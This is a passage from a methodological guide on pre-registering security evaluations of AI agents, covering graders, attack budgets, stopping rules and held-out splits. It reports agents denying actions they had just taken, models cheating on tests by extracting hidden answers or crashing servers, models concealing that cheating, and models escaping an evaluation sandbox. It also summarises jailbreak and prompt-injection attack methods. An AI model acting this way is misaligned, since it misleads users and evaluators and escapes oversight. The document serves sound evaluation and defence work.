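Evaluators should define the primary endpoint, the one outcome on which the main conclusion rests, and state where they will look for it. Huyut scored the actions that the agents executed. In 26% of the episodes with a violation, two model judges agreed that the agent had denied to the customer an action it had just taken. Typically, the agent processed a withdrawal from a loan after the deadline and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. Someone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Huyut concedes that the customer's scripted reply, which assumed a refusal, may have prompted some of these denials, but the agents had still taken the actions. The mail company therefore reads the action log and counts a forwarded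 bank statement as a successful attack even if the agent assures the user that it ignored a suspicious message.

Secondary endpoints help explain the main result but can't replace it. If the filter reduces concealment but leaves the attack success rate unchanged, the company has a negative result to report, and the effect on concealment becomes a new hypothesis to test.

### Graders, invalid runs and cheating

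Different grading methods can lead to opposite conclusions from the same outputs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a language model to judge whether responses were refusals. A simple search for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The rule for finding an answer in a response can also affect scores. The study took the last valid answer in each response because Llama 4 reasons at length before settling on an answer. This raised Llama 4's score on the bias benchmark from 76.7% to 93.0%. If the grader is a language model, Vaccaro wants the registration to include its version, its exact prompt and a procedure for disagreements between graders.

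The team should also decide before the first run how to score unreadable or missing answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gemini 3 Pro gave unreadable answers to 1.0% of the multiple-choice questions when it answered directly and to 3.4% under ReAct. ReAct made the model 1.6 points less safe if these answers count as unsafe, but 0.6 points safer if they are left out. Either rule is defensible, since the first measures what a user would get and the second measures the quality of the readable answers. But a team that picks the rule after seeing both results is also picking whether to report that ReAct made the model safer or less safe.

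Cheating had a much larger effect on a test in June 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to find its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what happened to such runs:

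| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, so it was not a neutral choice.

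METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, so nobody can accuse it of choosing the 11.3-hour figure to suit a conclusion. METR still declined to call any of the three figures robust, which seems right. Fixing a rule in advance determines which figure the report gives first, but not whether a model that took a shortcut could have solved the task without it.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own logs for the same problem. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that agents looked up solutions online during Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string. At least 0.3% of the logs contained a success obtained this way. On CVE-Bench, where the agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success in which the agent had only crashed the server by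 overloading it.

Some of this cheating came from unclear instructions. CAISI hadn't told the agents that they could not look up Cybench solutions, and on CVE-Bench it had banned research that it actually considered legitimate. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives new wording that lets an agent download and inspect the target's source code but not look up analyses of the vulnerability. An attempt counts as a failure if the agent causes the required outcome without exploiting the vulnerability, for example by overloading the server. CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. That rule is too vague for a pre-registration, because "rare" would be defined after the runs. An evaluator would do better to choose one treatment for the main result and promise to report the others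 beside it, given how far apart METR's figures were.

The plan also has to say how the evaluators will detect cheating, because asking the model is not enough. In the hacking tests described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat, and when questioned, models described what they had done as wrong in less than half of cases. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI combines an automated monitor with people who read the transcripts, and warns that the monitor may miss some attempts.

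Exclusions remove data, so readers need to know how many there were and why. *Safety Under Scaffolding* collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. It dropped 625 empty responses, 5 that the judge could not score, 66 with a mismatched prompt and 2,000 that came from the wrong model. Few plans anticipate every problem. For example, one of Ferrel's 100 simulations was useless because the script fired the mole before the measurements began.

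Finally, the company attaches its analysis script. It can test the script on invented data or on the development set, which is also a good way to find ambiguities in the plan.

### How to freeze a plan

Readers must be able to check that nobody changed the plan after seeing the data. The simplest solution is a public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which stores the plan and dates it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used OSF.

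Publishing the plan before the first run could give working attacks to criminals or reveal the held-out scenarios to the people tuning the defence. A security team can instead seal the registration, so that the registry records the date but keeps the text private until the results are out. Or it can publish a hash of the plan, a short string computed from the file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. When the team later publishes the plan, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the plan has changed.

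Huyut and Ferrel both hashed their plans before their first runs. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not when it was computed. A researcher could rewrite the plan and hash the new version, so the hash needs a date from an outsider, such as a registry. The mail company should hash its held-out scenarios, grader and analysis script together with the plan.

The model is harder to freeze because it usually runs on its developer's computers. Vaccaro asks for the exact version ("gpt-4-0125-preview", not just "GPT-4") and the date of access, since a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. If researchers can download the model, they should record a hash of the exact file. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, 2,000 responses that were supposed to come from Gemini 3 Pro came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and excluding them left the study with no Gemini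 results on one of its four benchmarks. The study also requested one of its models as "mistral-large-latest", a name that lets the provider choose the version.

### Pilots and amendments

A team that registers early may not yet know whether its test works. It can find out with a pilot, a small trial before the main experiment, but the pilot also gives the team a first look at the results.

Huyut hashed the plan and then ran a pilot of 560 episodes. The agents decided correctly in 97.3% to 100% of cases in every harness, a ceiling effect that left almost no room for one harness to do better than another. So Huyut made the tasks harder before the main run. The bank's manual grew from 11 sections to 40, customers gave calendar dates so the agent had to count the days itself, and each customer sent a second message. The hypotheses, models, harnesses and outcomes stayed the same.

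This amendment was sensible because it responded to the overall success rate, not to a gap between harnesses, so it had no obvious tendency to favour a hypothesis. Huyut's decision to keep the data from the second pilot was more doubtful. That pilot tested the harder tasks in 780 episodes, which make up a quarter of the final 3,120. The plan had provided for this, but Huyut had already changed the tasks once after seeing a pilot. If the second pilot had also disappointed, Huyut would have been tempted to change them again, and the final data would then have included only a pilot that went well. The mail company can avoid this problem by running its pilots on the 10 development families and leaving the pilot data out of the final analysis.

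*Safety Under Scaffolding* used an engineering pilot on about 5% of the cases only to check that the software ran, and excluded the pilot data from the analysis. It also used exploratory probes, which influenced only a later phase, not the four main hypotheses. The plan for that later phase called for new cases, but all 600 cases used also appeared in the main dataset, and the study didn't run the registered tests. It therefore presents the results of that phase as purely descriptive. A reader who knew only that the phase was registered would expect much stronger evidence.

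The main part of the study also changed. The questions registered as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were actually factual questions about AI. An addendum introduced proper sycophancy questions and kept the old ones as a control. The study also lists its other departures from the plan, including a sixth model, a different regression method and an output limit that was too low because of a configuration error, so readers can judge whether a change could have produced the result. For example, the study's software was built mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Without Opus, the largest scaffold effect shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effect of ReAct is no longer significant.

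A useful amendment gives the date, the old and new wording, the reason, and what data the team had seen by then. The last item matters most, because a change made before anyone has seen results from either arm can hardly favour one of them.

### Two templates

A team can base its registration on *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues that divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The team registers its plan at the end of the third phase, before its pilots, and explains every deviation at the end of the sixth. The accompanying paper, *PREP-Eval*, describes the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered". The protocol is aimed particularly at small and medium-sized teams without established procedures.

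Vaccaro's template, from a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers less of the project but covers the experiment in more detail. Researchers specify exact prompts, model settings, retry limits and rules for refused answers. They may run pilots before they register, but they must disclose how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. They also confirm that data collection for the registered experiment hasn't begun. If they expect to adjust the design, they write the decision rule in advance, for instance that they will switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. With such a rule, Huyut's amendment would have been a planned step.

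Carro and colleagues' PREP-Eval seems more useful for organising an evaluation, but Vaccaro's template seems the better form to fill in. In PREP-Eval's analysis phase, evaluators explore the data and adjust the analysis plan before they carry out the planned analysis, which is a weakness in confirmatory work. They must document the changes, but they make them after seeing the results. The mail company should therefore run its registered script before exploring the data.

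Another way to abuse Vaccaro's template is to run the whole experiment secretly, keep the version that worked and then register it. This would be expensive with human subjects, but with models it may cost a few dollars, and repeating the same prompts will probably give much the same result. Horton and colleagues concluded in 2023 that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, that cheap experiments need registration more because researchers can try so many versions unseen. Vaccaro admits that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilots, but argues that a dated record and shared raw outputs make lying riskier. For the mail agent, having someone outside the filter team keep the held-out scenarios would also prevent the team from running them in secret.

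Both templates are meant for AI experiments in general, so a security team has to add entries about the attacker, such as what the attacker knows about the defence, how many attempts each scenario allows and when the attempts end.

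## How large is the attacker's budget, and when does the experiment stop?

The mail company still has to write two rules about stopping. The attack budget determines when the attacker gives up on a scenario, and the stopping rule determines when the evaluators stop collecting data. A larger attack budget makes the system easier to break, so it changes what the experiment measures. Changing the stopping rule doesn't do that, but it affects how often the evaluators reach a wrong conclusion.

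### What the attacker may spend

An evaluator can state the budget in attempts, queries, tokens, money or hours of human work. An attempt is one complete try at the attacker's goal, and a query is one call to the system. A single attempt may include hundreds of queries if an attack program uses them to refine one message. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and generate, so a token budget limits attacks that use very long messages. Hours matter most when people carry out the attacks.

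Unequal budgets can decide a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model, in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring method sampled 392 responses to each request (8 under each of 49 model settings) and picked the most promising one. The other method got a single response. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. The lower-scoring method still used plenty of computation, since it ran 500 optimisation steps on each request.

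Sending the same harmful request repeatedly is a surprisingly strong attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 undisguised requests 50 times to a smaller Llama 2 model at a high temperature, 83% of the requests worked at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader. A new attack should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes this check by having the models answer the unchanged requests several times, alongside its comparison of eight jailbreak methods.

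Equal budgets are harder to define when the defence makes queries more expensive. Suppose the filter raises the cost of a query from 2 to 3 cents, and the attacker has $3 per scenario. That buys 150 queries without the filter and 100 with it. If the filter blocks nothing and every query has a 1% chance of success, the attacker succeeds in 78% of scenarios without the filter and 63% with it. The 15-point gap is a real benefit if the attacker pays for the queries, for instance by renting the product to practise on. But an attacker who sends ordinary mail pays nothing for the filter, so in that case the gap is an artefact of the dollar budget. The mail company should give both arms the same number of attempts and report the filter's cost separately.

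### Success within k attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

This holds for a single scenario but fails if the evaluator uses the average $p$ of many scenarios, because the result depends on how success rates vary between them. The average success rate per attempt is 10% in every row of this table.

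| Success rate per attempt | Within 1 | Within 5 | Within 25 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every scenario | 10% | 41% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Moderate spread (most scenarios below 20%) | 10% | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| Wide spread (most scenarios below 1%) | 10% | 21% | 32% | 41% |
| 100% in one scenario out of ten, 0% in the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The two middle rows use beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters (1, 9) and (0.1, 0.9). The top row gives the highest possible value for each number of attempts, so putting an average into the formula overstates the danger unless all scenarios are equally hard.

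CAISI's hijacking tests show the effect in a real agent. The tests used five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. NIST reports an average success rate of 57% for single attempts and 80% after 25 attempts. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, practically all would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must have been far harder than average. With only five goals, though, the 80% figure could be quite different for another set.

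The spread of success rates across requests can change even when the average doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 model settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more of the requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, and 49 tries were often enough for one to succeed.

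The ranking of attacks can also depend on $k$. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. On the first attempt, randomly altering letters and capitals succeeded less often than having a trained model write a misleading ending for each request. The random alterations were ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the misleading endings.

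Few evaluators can run 1,000 attempts per scenario. Running only 100, estimating $p$ separately for each scenario and inserting those estimates into the formula underestimates the risk. If a scenario's true $p$ is 0.2%, there is an 82% chance that all 100 attempts fail, which makes both its estimated $p$ and its predicted risk zero. The real chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 86%. Across three attacks, two models and two graders, this method's predictions were off by 12.0 points on average.

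Feng and colleagues reduced the average error to 1.7 points by fitting a beta distribution to all the scenarios together. If $S_n$ is the measured success within $n$ attempts and $\alpha$ is the first parameter of the fitted distribution, their prediction for $N$ attempts is

$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $S_{100} = 60\%$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 80%. The predicted curve always climbs towards 100%, but the true curve would level off below 100% if a filter blocked some scenarios every time. The mail company therefore shouldn't extrapolate far without checking a few scenarios at the larger budget.

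For budgets no larger than the number of runs already made, no extrapolation is necessary. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact formula. If $s$ of $M$ stored runs succeeded, the chance that $k$ runs drawn at random from them include a success is

$$1-\binom{M-s}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}$$

Each mail scenario has 20 runs per arm (4 wordings, 5 runs each). If 2 of them succeed, the estimated chance that at least one of 5 attempts succeeds is 45%. The company can calculate this for each scenario and then average the results.

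The attempts must differ, however. Repeating the same message to a model that always gives the same answer counts as one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* had to rerun its whole experiment with the model's temperature set to 1.0 because of this problem. It now recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, which should give a value close to 1.

The evaluator also has to say whether one success is enough. One is enough for a thief who needs the bank statement once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all $k$ attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. An attack that works 90% of the time almost always succeeds at least once in 25 attempts, but it succeeds in all 25 only 7% of the time.

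### Why stopping at the first success distorts the rate

An attacker who has obtained the bank statement has no reason to continue, and an evaluator can save money by stopping there too. Stopping at the first success doesn't change the share of scenarios broken within the budget, but it biases the success rate per attempt.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 50% of attempts in half the scenarios and on 1% in the other half, so the average success rate is 25.5%. The attacker may make up to 25 attempts per scenario and stops at the first success. An easy scenario then takes 2 attempts on average and a hard one about 22. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives only 5%, because most of the attempts are in hard scenarios.

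Calculating a rate for each scenario first and then averaging creates the opposite error. In a scenario with a true rate of 10%, the attack sometimes succeeds on the first attempt, and the scenario then counts as 100%. Over many repetitions, its calculated rate would average about 25%. The company can avoid both errors by completing all 20 runs in every scenario, even when an early one succeeds.

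### A competition without a fixed budget

In the Gray Swan competition described earlier, the 464 participants chose how to spread their roughly 272,000 attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates depend heavily on the denominator. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, so the overall success rate is 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The success rate against Gemini is therefore about 3 times the rate against Opus per scenario, compared with 17 times per attempt.

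Effort was also uneven, with about 50 participants accounting for 88% of the activity. The organisers removed exact duplicates but still counted an attack with one changed word as new. In a sample of the successful attacks, they found 63 nearly identical ones from the same participant that presented the situation to the agent as a simulation.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences between models are nevertheless real. They hid the models' names, most models faced 130 to 160 participants, and the ranking stayed fairly stable as attempts accumulated. A later test treated the models more equally by running 2,679 of the successful attacks on each of them (slightly fewer on those that can't read images). Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, now did better than Qwen3 VL, at 53%, and Nova 1 Premier, at 51%. The ranking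 seems solid at the top, but at the bottom it depends on how attackers spend their effort. The second test isn't neutral either, since 344 of its attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini and only 44 against Opus.

### What repeated looks do to the false-positive rate

For the evaluators' own stopping rule, suppose the filter does nothing at all. The company calculates a p-value after every fourth family and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. Each look gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result, and one is enough to end the experiment. The statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues worked out the effect in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures for looks at equal intervals:

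| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five looks at the data give a 14% chance of a false positive. Five separate experiments would give a higher chance, because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain eventually.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which both treatments had a true success rate of 30%. With 143 patients per arm, treatment had succeeded for 29 patients in one arm and 45 in the other (p = 0.042). At the end of the trial, the difference was still 16 patients, but that was only 4.5 percentage points (p = 0.212).

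The simplest protection is a fixed sample, where the company runs all 20 families and tests once. This is probably the best choice for an experiment that takes an afternoon. Planned early looks at the results are more useful when human attackers charge by the hour or each run takes a day.

### Boundaries for early looks

In a group-sequential design, the evaluators fix in advance how many times they will look at the data, and they require stronger evidence at each look than they would for a single test. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look. With five looks, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0158, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Pocock applies this to a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, the p-value was below 0.05 but not below 0.0158, so the result was "interesting but inconclusive".

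The O'Brien–Fleming version is very strict early and less strict later. The test statistic $Z$ is the estimated gap divided by its standard error. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that the value $Z$ must exceed is proportional to $1/\sqrt{I}$, where $I$ is the amount of information collected so far. This suits security evaluations because early results are unstable and the final test's significance level stays close to the usual 0.05.

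Both versions assume looks at equal intervals. Alpha spending relaxes this. The evaluators choose a function that says how much of the 5% false-positive risk they may have used by the time a given share of the information is in. If a look comes a little early or late, they recalculate the boundary from the function. For an O'Brien–Fleming-like function with looks after 10, 15 and 20 families, the boundaries are:

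| Families completed | Share of information | Risk used so far | $Z$ must exceed | p-value must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.3% | 2.96 | 0.0031 |
| 15 | 75% | 1.9% | 2.36 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 100% | 5% | 2.01 | 0.044 |

The first two boundaries also appear in *A randomized control trial to compare mortality*, a study of blood transfusions in Uganda.

Suppose that after 10 families the filter has lowered the attack success rate by an average of 8 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points between families. The standard error is $10/\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2 points, so $Z$ is 2.53. A t-test, which allows for the small number of families, gives a p-value of about 0.032. The boundary at this point is 0.0031, so the company continues, whereas a team without a plan would stop and announce success. After 15 families the average reduction is 7 points and the p-value is about 0.017, which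 is below the boundary for 15 families, so the company may stop.

If the experiment had continued to 20 families, the reduction might have shrunk to 6 points. Experiments that stop early for success tend to exaggerate effects, because they stop when the results happen to look good. A company that wants to know whether the reduction exceeds 5 points may therefore prefer to run all 20 families, even after the results cross a stopping boundary.

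Evaluators can also stop an experiment because it has become unlikely to succeed, which statisticians call stopping for futility. They typically stop if the estimated chance that the finished experiment would show a significant effect is below 10% or 20%. Ciolino and colleagues point out that this doesn't increase false positives but does reduce power, since some of the stopped experiments would have shown a significant effect if they had continued.

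### Tests that allow a look at any time

In 1945, Abraham Wald published a test that allowed a decision after every observation, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, the test never became common in clinical trials, possibly because a trial might never reach a decision. Modern anytime-valid tests build on the same idea and keep their false-positive guarantee no matter when evaluators check the results or stop the experiment.

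Such a test can be set up as a bet. The company starts with 1 imaginary dollar and stakes half of its money on each new family. If attacks in that family succeed less often with the filter, the company wins its stake and its money grows by a factor of 1.5. If they succeed more often, its money halves. Ties change nothing. If the filter is useless and both results are equally likely, the game is fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore declare success whenever it reaches 20 dollars, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

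Eight wins in a row would be enough, since $1.5^8$ is 25.6. A simple one-sided test planned for exactly five families would need only five wins, because the chance of five in a row with a useless filter is 3.1%. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires three more families here. Better bets would also use the size of each reduction, which this one ignores.

Bayesian methods offer another way to decide when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes stopping when the evidence favours one hypothesis from stopping when an estimate is precise enough, and provides software for the latter. It relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the data and the prior assumptions, regardless of why data collection ended. This doesn't guarantee a 5% false-positive rate, so a team that wants one must check it separately, for instance by simulation. The method can also fail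 if the evaluators choose new test items based on earlier results, or if the model changes during the evaluation.

All flexible designs make a result harder to reproduce exactly. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the stopping point depends on observed performance, so two runs of the same evaluation may end with different sample sizes.

### Looks should count scenarios, not runs

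How much information the company has at a look after 600 of the 1,200 runs depends on which runs they are. If they come from 10 complete families, it has half its information about hostile mail. If they are half the runs of every prompt in all 20 families, it has about 97%, by the earlier breakdown of variation for the rate in one arm. Evaluators who set the share of information to 50% in the second case would apply the wrong boundary. If they also treated the runs as independent, even the first look would produce far too many false positives.

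The company should therefore put the families in random order beforehand, finish each family in both arms, and look at the results only after completing a family. Since a new family is roughly independent of the old ones, the ordinary stopping boundaries then apply approximately. Medical trials that randomise whole hospitals or villages face the same problem. *The need to balance merits and limitations from different disciplines* reports that Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries work for yes-or-no outcomes in such trials if all groups start at the same time and add patients gradually, but that little is known about other arrangements.

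Someone outside the filter team should do the early analyses and announce only whether to continue. Pocock recommended some secrecy because doctors who see interim results may change their behavior. Similarly, engineers who see that the filter is losing may want to change it.

### When an agent leaves the test environment

Some events should end a run at once, regardless of how much of the attack budget remains or how many families are complete. A commentary in SC Media describes how OpenAI models escaped an isolated evaluation in 2026 through an unknown flaw in a software proxy and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Evaluators can't count on outsiders to alert them. In the Anthropic incidents discussed earlier, two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until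 Anthropic told them.

The mail company could write a rule that a network monitor ends the run if the agent contacts any address outside an approved list or uses a real password. All other runs in the same environment, in both arms, would then pause until someone outside the filter team has found the cause. The monitor has to work independently of the agent, which may act as if it were still in a simulation.

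The commentary also recommends keeping a dated record of every run, with the environment's version, its actual network access and the model's configuration. If the company later finds that one version of the environment had an open connection, it can use these records to identify the affected runs. It should then discard all runs made with that version and repeat those scenarios in both arms. Discarding only the runs in which the agent escaped would select runs by their outcome.

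If the agent escaped an environment that worked as intended, the halted runs are part of the result. Suppose the company halts 30 runs without the filter and 5 with it. Attackers succeed in 345 of the 1,170 completed runs without the filter and 286 of the 1,195 with it.

| Treatment of halted runs | Without filter | With filter | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 29.5% | 23.9% | 5.6 |
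| Count as failed attacks | 28.8% | 23.8% | 4.9 |
| Count as successful attacks | 31.3% | 24.3% | 7.0 |

One of these reductions is below the company's 5-point minimum and two are above it. Leaving out the halted runs biases the results, because an agent following an attacker's instructions is probably more likely to contact a forbidden address. The plan should say that a halted run counts as a successful attack if the log shows the attacker had already reached the goal. For the other halted runs, the company can report the results under both extreme assumptions. It should also report the number of escapes in each arm as a separate outcome, since an escape is serious even if the attacker gained nothing from it.

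A safety stop may also end the whole experiment, say after 12 of the 20 families. The company can then analyse the completed families and use all its remaining false-positive risk on that last test, but only if the stop was unrelated to the difference between the arms. If successful attacks on the unfiltered agent caused the escapes, the stop was related to that difference, and the company should treat the comparison as exploratory.

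## How should scenarios be divided into development and held-out sets?

The mail company wants to tune its filter on a third of its scenarios and judge it on the rest. If the two sets are too similar, the filter can do well just by recognising messages it was tuned on.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it has to predict, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship doesn't exist outside the dataset, so it usually makes a model look better than it is. Suppose all four wordings of a scenario contain a fake invoice from the same invented supplier. If two wordings go into the development set and two into the held-out set, the company might build a filter that blocks any message naming that supplier.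 The filter would pass the test but miss fake invoices from any other supplier.

Shuffling all 360 prompts and taking 120 for development puts prompts from almost every family in both sets. The table compares this with shuffling whole scenarios or whole families. For the last column, we assume the filter lowers the attack success rate from 30% to 10% in families with at least one prompt in the development set, and to 24% in all other families.

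| What the company shuffles | Held-out prompts with another wording of the same scenario in development | Held-out prompts with a family member in development | Measured reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 71% | 99% | 20 |
| Scenarios | 0% | 56% | 14 |
| Families | 0% | 0% | 6 |

The 20-point reduction measures how well the filter handles new copies of tricks used in its development, which would be the right figure if attackers only recycled old mail. The company wants to make a claim about hostile mail in general, so it needs the 6-point reduction. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests jailbreak detectors both ways on one collection of prompts from nine sources. One split mixes the prompts at random, and the other uses four sources for training and the remaining five for testing.

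### A split by family, step by step

The company should divide its scenarios before anyone starts tuning the filter.

1. Record where each scenario came from. The record names the author, the public dataset or real incident behind the scenario, any template, and any model that generated wordings.

2. Group everything that descends from one source. Paraphrases, translations and disguised versions stay with the original. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, gives the medical equivalent, which is to keep all samples from one patient on the same side. Whole datasets can be relatives too. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, merged two collections of attacks because both used identical system prompts for protecting a password.

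3. Search for near-duplicates across the groups. Two employees may have copied the same example from the web. A common method breaks each message into short overlapping strings of characters, gives rare strings more weight, and calculates a similarity between 0 (no strings in common) and 1 (the same strings in the same proportions). If message A nearly matches B, and B nearly matches C, their groups all become one family. This method misses a fake invoice rewritten in entirely new words, so somebody should also compare the ideas behind the families.

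4. Sort the families into threes with similar difficulty and similar attacker goals. The company can estimate difficulty from expert opinion or from an older agent. Running the current agent on every family would reveal held-out results too early.

5. From each three, draw one family at random for development and hold out the other two. All wordings and runs follow their family. The company should keep the first draw, because a team that redraws until the split looks good is choosing its own test.

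6. Freeze the two lists and the scenario files, and hash them together with the plan.

7. Log every access to the held-out set, with the person, date, reason and what they saw. Seeing only a total score counts as access, since an engineer can use it to decide what to change next.

Without the fourth step, splitting by source can produce a lopsided test set. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, about 97% of the 3,296 prompts in the source-based test set are jailbreaks. The remaining 100 or so harmless prompts are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

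*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for detectors that separate prompt injections from harmless text, follows several of these steps. Many of its prompts are paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Shire and Kim kept each original prompt in the same set as all its paraphrases and disguised versions when they divided the 35,000 prompts into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for validation and 3,918 for testing. They published SHA-256 hashes of the files. They also made additional test sets for unusual conditions and filtered some of these to remove prompts too similar to the training prompts, with 0.90 as the similarity limit.

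A split by family can leave similarities between training and test prompts. In their dataset, the same model paraphrased material on both sides, so the prompts share its style even when they have no common ancestor. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.997 on test prompts derived from templates and 0.983 on those from real sources.

The same detector had a much larger problem with false alarms. It wrongly flagged 48% of 600 harmless prompts written for the project to resemble attacks, and 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security and related topics from public collections. Shire and Kim then added harmless prompts in the project's style to the training data. False alarms fell to 0.1% on the project's own test prompts but stayed at 31% on the public ones. None of the test prompts had appeared in training. If Shire and Kim had tested only on the project's prompts, they would have concluded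 that the extra training had solved the problem. The mail company should therefore hold out some families written by people who wrote none of the development families.

### Which differences should be new?

The company's split holds out attack techniques, such as the fake invoice. Attacker goals, such as stealing a login code, and the agent's tools appear in both sets. Holding out goals or tools instead would support a different claim.

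| What is new in the held-out set | Example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Two of the four wordings of each scenario | The filter works on new phrasings of known scenarios |
| Attacker goal | Every scenario about login codes | It works when known tricks serve new goals |
| Attack technique | All fake invoices | It works against new tricks |
| Tool | Every scenario that uses the calendar | It keeps working when the agent gains new abilities |
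| Environment | Mailboxes from another company | It works for other customers |

*Membrane* (2026), a study of a defence that learns from earlier attacks, holds out attacker goals. It assigns 80 of 400 harmful requests from a public collection to training and the other 320 to evaluation, and only then uses attack programs to turn each request into jailbreaks. The two sets share no requests but use the same six attack methods, so the evaluation shows how the defence handles new goals but provides little evidence about new methods.

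The dimension that will matter most is hard to guess. *DriftNet* (2026) trains a detector to recognise hijacked agents from their actions. No task template appears on both sides of its split, so that the detector can't score well by recognising the task. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests simpler detectors on the same dataset and holds out one dimension after another. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a hijacked session higher than a harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

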